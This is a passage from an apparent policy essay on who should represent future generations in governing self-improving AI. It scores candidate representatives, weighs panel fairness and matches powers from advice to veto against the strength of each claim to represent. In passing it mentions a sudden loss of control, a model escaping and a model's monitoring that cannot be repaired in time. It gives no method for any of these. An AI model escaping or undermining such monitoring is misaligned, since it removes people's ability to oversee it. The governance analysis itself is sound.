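| Advocacy body | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **Slow loss of influence** | | | | | |
| Safety institute | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Harmed public | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Advocacy body | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

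By these totals, the selectors would choose the institute for a sudden loss of control and the harmed public for a slow loss of influence. A single representative for all AI risks would therefore be the wrong choice in at least one of the two cases. The totals are also sensitive to how the criteria are weighted. If the selectors counted motive twice, the charity would tie with the institute at 9 in the sudden case and with the harmed public at 10 in the slow one.

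A deeper fault of adding up scores is that a high score on one test can make up for a zero on another. The institute, for example, wins the sudden case despite scoring zero on experience. The selectors could instead require a score of at least 1 on every test. In the slow case, the harmed public and the charity would then pass, and the institute would fail. In the sudden case, nobody would pass, because the institute and the charity score zero on experience and the harmed public scores zero on foresight.

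A joint panel could solve this problem if it took its best member's score on each test. The three candidates together would then score 3 for foresight, 1 for experience, 3 for motive and 2 for checks in the sudden case, which is enough to pass. The harmed public could also pass with only the institute or only the charity. Although the harmed public has the lowest total of the three, the institute and the charity could not pass without it.

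### Whether pooling is fair

Pooling makes sense for foresight, because if the institute's delegate knows how a model might escape, she can explain it to the others before they vote. Experience is harder to share, but someone who grew up under a dictatorship can at least tell the panel when it is assuming that people will be free to complain.

The best-member rule is too lenient for motive and checks, which don't pool in the same way. One member's concern for people in 2090 doesn't make another member care about them, and auditing one member doesn't reveal what another is hiding. Every voting member should therefore have to meet both tests individually. In the example, all three candidates score at least 2 for motive and 1 for checks, so the panel still passes under the stricter rule.

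Such a panel may still be unfair in practice. Suppose the government wants to replace most of its benefits officers with AI systems, and a mother who spent years fighting a false accusation of fraud sits on the panel. She warns that a right of appeal means little if the remaining officers are afraid to overrule the system. The institute's delegate and the campaigner find no data to support her and outvote her two to one. The panel scores 3 for experience, even though her experience had no effect on the decision.

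This is unfair to her, because she has lent her name to a decision she opposed, and the government can now tell the public that victims of automated systems were involved. It is more unfair to future people, because the panel's claim to represent them rested on her experience, which the other members set aside.

Giving her a veto would go too far, since she may be mistaken, and in the sudden case she might block a decision she did not understand. Her powers could instead depend on how relevant her experience is. In the slow case, where it is highly relevant, she should be able to make the panel postpone its decision and look for the missing evidence, even if no other member agrees. In the sudden case, she should have a right to a written answer from the other members but need the support of one of them to force a postponement.

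The EU citizens' proposal would instead give experts and citizens separate parts of the council, so that experts could not outvote citizens within the citizens' part. This would help only if each part could publish its own opinion or both had to agree, because the larger part would still win if the council added up everyone's votes. People chosen by lot bring everyday experience rather than experience of a particular harm, so an AI council would need to reserve some places for people like the mother.

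### Matching powers to claims

The panel's power should depend on how good its claim to represent future people is, and on how much it could harm the living if it were wrong. Bad advice does little harm if others are free to ignore it, but some patients may die because of a needless delay.

| Power | What others must do | Example | Claim that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Luxembourg's High Council for Sustainable Development | Relevant knowledge or experience |
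| Right to a reply | Give reasons for rejecting a recommendation | Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development | A narrow brief, good motives and outside checks, as well as relevant knowledge or experience |
| Delay | Wait for a limited time | Israel's former commissioner | A score of at least 1 on every test, alone or as a panel, and a decision that calls for a representative |
| Veto | Give up the plan | None of Rose's 25 bodies, unless a long delay counts | Authorization or removal by the people represented |

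**Advice** suits most advocacy charities and the safety institute, which knows a great deal but has no mandate to represent anyone. It is also the easiest power to ignore. Rose found that nearly all the bodies he studied could give advice, but only four could oblige others to address it.

A right to a reply hardly burdens the living. Belgium's council and Luxembourg's are much alike, except that the Belgian government has to give reasons when it rejects a recommendation. The reasons may be poor, but journalists and later officials can quote them. If the agency had to state in writing that it was allowing a 60-day wait even though nobody could repair the new model's monitoring in that time, some of its members might reconsider. This right is strong enough for a body that fails one of the tests but has a record of sincere and careful work.

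Delay suits decisions about self-improving AI unusually well because the agency can end a wait that proves unnecessary but cannot restore control that people have lost. Repeated delays can add up to a veto, so the law could let the panel extend the wait only once for each new generation of models, by 30 days. Over six generations, the extensions would total 180 days, which would do real harm to the sick but fall far short of a ban. After each extension, the agency would have to vote again in public, so the final decision would rest with people whom elected politicians appoint and can replace.

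No candidate has a good enough claim to a **veto**. People in 2090 cannot dismiss a representative who blocks a medicine in their name, as voters today can dismiss a member of parliament who blocks a popular law. Jones and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Rupert Read for a third house of the British parliament, whose randomly chosen "guardians" could veto laws that threaten future people's basic needs. They reject it partly because institutions with vetoes have not lasted. This practical objection rests on very few cases, and a more popular institution might overcome it, but the moral objection would remain because future people still could not remove the guardians.

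Jones and colleagues recommend keeping an institution's powers in proportion to how legitimate the public and politicians think it is. This helps the institution survive, but it can conflict with moral legitimacy. A famous campaigner who knows nothing about AI might have enough public support to win a veto, while a well-qualified panel might be too obscure to keep even a power of delay. The agency should use the tests to set an upper limit on a panel's powers, and start the panel below that limit if the public has never heard of it. After a few years of published decisions, Congress could raise the panel's powers to the limit.

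Congress should also plan for vacancies, since Israel's parliament eliminated its commissioner by not appointing a successor. Members could stay on for up to a year until their successors arrive. If a seat were still vacant after that, the minimum wait for every new model would double until the seat was filled. This would give companies that want a short wait a reason to want future generations represented.
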